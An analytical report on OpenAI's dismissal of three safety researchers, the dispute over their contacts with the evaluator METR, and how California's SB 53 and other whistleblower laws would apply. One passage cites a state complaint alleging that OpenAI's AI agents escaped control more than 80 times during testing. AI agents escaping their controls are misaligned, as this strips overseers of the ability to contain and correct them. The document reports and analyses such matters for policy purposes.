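A contract that permits criticism does little for employees who think they will lose their jobs for talking. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the newspaper reported that they were dismissed for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said at the time that the three had "mishandled sensitive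 information outside established company procedures".

Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the attack independently. METR published its report in late August, about a month before the dismissals.

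The three replied on 8 October in a four-page letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gave a separate account of each case:

- Korbak said he had made every effort to follow the company's policies "as they then stood", and that investigators needed close contact with METR to build trust. He wrote on X that OpenAI had told him, verbally and not in writing, that the problem was the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added.
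- Balesni had been working with people at other organisations on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that humans can follow what a model is doing and why. He said he had kept his managers informed, discussed the work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing material.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it had not done so. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

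They also denied giving The Information the material for a September article about the technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. They said the article had damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

OpenAI responded the next day that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*). According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), the company said it had found a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and praised the researchers' willingness to challenge ideas. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation.

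Neither side has said what Korbak gave METR, so it is impossible to judge the most important of the three cases. The accounts conflict most directly over the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues say the company was developing them "in real time" during an unprecedented investigation. The dated text of those policies would largely settle this. OpenAI can hardly blame someone for a conversation that took place before it wrote the relevant rule, but an appeal to the working norms of the time is a weak defence if the rule was explicit and years old.

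Wang's case suggests a general investigation into how staff handled information more than punishment for contact with outside evaluators, since opening an executive's email has nothing to do with METR. On her account, dismissal was a harsh response to a mistake she had reported herself. OpenAI may have evidence that would make the dismissal look less harsh, and employers often keep such evidence private for legal reasons. But OpenAI publicly accused three named people of misconduct without saying what they had done, so they cannot properly answer the accusation.

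More broadly, the researchers complain that the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. This could be true even if OpenAI had good reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher has $4 million in unvested shares and sees a 2% chance of being fired for sending an evaluator a technical note. The expected loss is $80,000, and nobody will reward them for sending the note. They will probably wait for a lawyer's approval, and the note may arrive after the evaluator has finished. If OpenAI explained exactly what the three had done wrong, other employees would know which conduct to avoid and could otherwise carry on as before.

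The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify giving outside evaluators less access. They asked the company to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI said on 9 October that it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors. The terms of those contracts will be better evidence of the company's attitude to scrutiny than anything either side has said so far.

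### Protecting secrets while evaluators work

OpenAI has good reasons to control what its staff tell METR, whatever happened in these cases. METR also works inside rival labs, with near-employee access at Anthropic, so a researcher who describes an unreleased design to METR is telling an organisation in daily contact with a competitor. Details of an unrepaired security flaw would be dangerous to share with almost anyone. Balesni's work carried a further risk, because companies that agree on which designs to avoid must reveal something about the designs they are considering.

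An evaluator who receives only approved documents can easily miss what the company left out, as METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report showed. Evaluators learn from informal conversations which records to ask for, and these conversations are the hardest kind of contact for a company to supervise.

A written agreement could reduce the conflict. It might name the employees who can answer an evaluator's questions without permission, list the few subjects that need approval, such as model weights and unreleased designs, and require the company to decide each request within a day or two. It could also say that an employee who makes a first mistake in good faith will be corrected, not dismissed. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for clear rules of this sort. Such rules would also protect the company, because an employee who broke them could not claim to have misunderstood.

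### What the law protects

Most private employment in California is "at will", so an employer can dismiss someone for any reason that is not illegal, and does not have to state it. A dismissed whistleblower therefore needs a statute that covers their position, the subject of their report and the person who received it.

| Law | Who | What they report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with similar duties who can investigate | A lawsuit, court orders, legal fees |
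| California's general whistleblower law | Any employee | A breach of a law or regulation | Government, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate | Reinstatement, lost pay, a penalty of up to $10,000 |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, for the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and others | A breach of the AI Act | The company or an authority, and the public in some cases | Compensation and other remedies under national law |
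| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Workers | A crime, a breach of a legal duty, or danger to health or safety, among other things | The employer or certain authorities, and others under stricter conditions | Compensation with no upper limit |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill | Current and former employees and contractors | A breach of federal law involving AI, a security weakness, or a poor response to a serious danger | Federal authorities, Congress, a manager | Reinstatement, double lost pay, damages |

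SB 53 also bars developers from making or enforcing contracts that prevent the disclosures it protects, so a confidentiality agreement can't block a report to the attorney general. But the act defines narrowly who qualifies for protection. A pretraining researcher like Jacob Coxon probably wouldn't qualify, because his job was to make models more capable. The danger reported must also meet the act's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

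The European Commission's AI Office opened an encrypted, anonymous reporting channel in November 2025, but the EU whistleblower directive did not cover reports about the AI Act until August 2026. The directive can protect someone who goes to the press if the authorities fail to act within a set period, usually three months, or if the danger to the public is imminent. A researcher in San Francisco can use the channel, but would have great difficulty enforcing European employment rights against an American employer. DeepMind's London staff have to rely on British law, which voids any contract term that would stop a worker making a protected disclosure. The lifetime clause therefore could not lawfully have prevented staff from making protected disclosures about safety. Someone who objected to a military contract only on moral grounds would have had much less protection.

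The federal bill would close several of these gaps, since it covers contractors and has no 50-casualty threshold. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties, and a matching House bill followed. Both went to committee, and neither is known to have passed. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

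### When breaking a promise is legal

These laws leave out much of what is in dispute. When OpenAI reportedly gave its superalignment team far less computing power than it had promised, it broke no obvious law. An employee who had reported the shortfall to a regulator would have had little protection. Someone who revealed today that a lab had quietly dropped a red line on surveillance would probably have little protection either, if the surveillance itself was lawful.

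SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so breaking a promise in a framework also breaches the act, and covered employees can report it to the attorney general. But labs make many promises in blog posts, speeches and contracts. Altman's promise of access for outside evaluators, for example, would be covered only if OpenAI put it in its framework. A lab can also remove a promise from its framework, and an employee who then reports that the lab has stopped keeping it is no longer reporting a breach of the act.

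Laws against misleading the public may cover more. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's unfair competition law. It alleges that the company assured the public it tested its models under strict control while ignoring or missing signs that AI agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies. A coalition of advocacy groups has sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

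No court has yet ruled on the allegations in either case. If a court accepts that a false safety assurance can break the unfair competition law, employees would benefit as well as consumers. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee, not just safety staff, who reports what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of a statute, and that would then include a false safety assurance. As under the FTC Act, this would not help much when a lab had openly withdrawn a promise.

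According to the attorney general's complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. If that is accurate, regulators need employees to come forward, because the attorney general's office would learn far more from one well-informed employee than from those answers.

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued xAI and its parent company SpaceX in June 2026, alleging that he lost his job for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). He had left in September 2025, before SB 53 took effect. 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting, says he feared that the chatbot Grok would encourage discrimination and spread information about weapons of mass destruction.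 Neglecting safety is not in itself illegal, so he argues in the lawsuit that xAI's neglect may have broken existing laws on consumer protection, unfair business practices, the internet, and weapons and explosives.

### The OpenAI dismissals under SB 53

The three dismissals show that whistleblower protection depends heavily on who receives a report. SB 53 clearly covers OpenAI as a developer, but it is an open question whether the law covers the researchers and what they disclosed.

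| Question | Korbak | Balesni | Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the job involve managing the risk of critical safety incidents? | Very likely | Very likely | Probably, since she co-led work on safety cases |
| What did they disclose? | Unknown | Material on keeping models monitorable, contents unknown | Unknown, and opening an email is not a disclosure |
| Did they reasonably believe it showed catastrophic danger or a breach of the act? | Unknown | Possibly, if he warned of a specific danger | Unknown |
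| Did it go to someone on the act's list? | METR is not on it, and any report to managers is unknown | Senior executives probably are, outside organisations are not | Unknown |
| What reason for dismissal did they report? | The way he communicated with METR | He believes OpenAI put its near-term interests before safety | Access to an executive's email |

The act is therefore unlikely to protect Korbak's conversations with METR, even if he told its staff about a grave danger. It might well have protected him if he had sent the same information to the attorney general. This is odd, because METR has far more technical expertise than most government offices and OpenAI had brought it in. Legislators may have worried that a longer list of recipients would let employees pass secrets to almost anyone who called themselves an evaluator. They could have addressed that concern by adding only organisations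 that the developer had already hired.

Balesni has the better argument because he discussed his work with executives, but he would have to show that he warned them about a specific danger rather than just expressing a general view about industry standards. Wang would need to point to another report she made, since telling an executive about a misdirected email has nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

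If any of them got this far, they would need to show only that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The burden would then shift to OpenAI to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. Its investigation file would be central to that defence, and a lawsuit could force it to hand over much of the file. On the public evidence, none of the three has an obviously strong claim under SB 53. That does not mean OpenAI treated them fairly, because the act's legal test is much narrower than fairness.

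### Reporting inside the labs

SB 53 requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous safety reports. They must send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and pass reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter. The labs' own policies differ mainly in what they add to these requirements.

OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline in 2024 and published its policy on raising concerns that October, before most of its rivals published theirs. The policy forbids retaliation. The October 2026 dismissals do not show that OpenAI broke the policy, but staff who doubt the company's account of those dismissals will trust the hotline less.

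Anthropic has made a more specific promise about contracts. In July 2024 one of its founders admitted that some of its severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement clauses, and said the company would not enforce those clauses against people who raised safety concerns. That October it added a promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy that no such clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed. This addresses both problems in OpenAI's old agreements. But the promise is about safety, so it might not cover an employee who objected to a military contract on moral grounds.

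Google relies largely on a company-wide code of conduct, which forbids retaliation but was not written for AI risks. The code was in force for years while DeepMind had its lifetime clause. xAI said in its 2025 safety framework that employees could report concerns about imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. The law already allowed much the same thing. Kim's pending lawsuit is about how the company treated someone who raised concerns internally.

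Reports through all these channels go first to people the company employs or appoints, some of whom may have approved the decision in question. Labs could also let staff report to their embedded evaluators. METR's team at Anthropic would be an obvious choice, since it already sees confidential material. Employees who used such a channel would still need a written promise of protection, because SB 53 does not list evaluators among the people they can safely tell.
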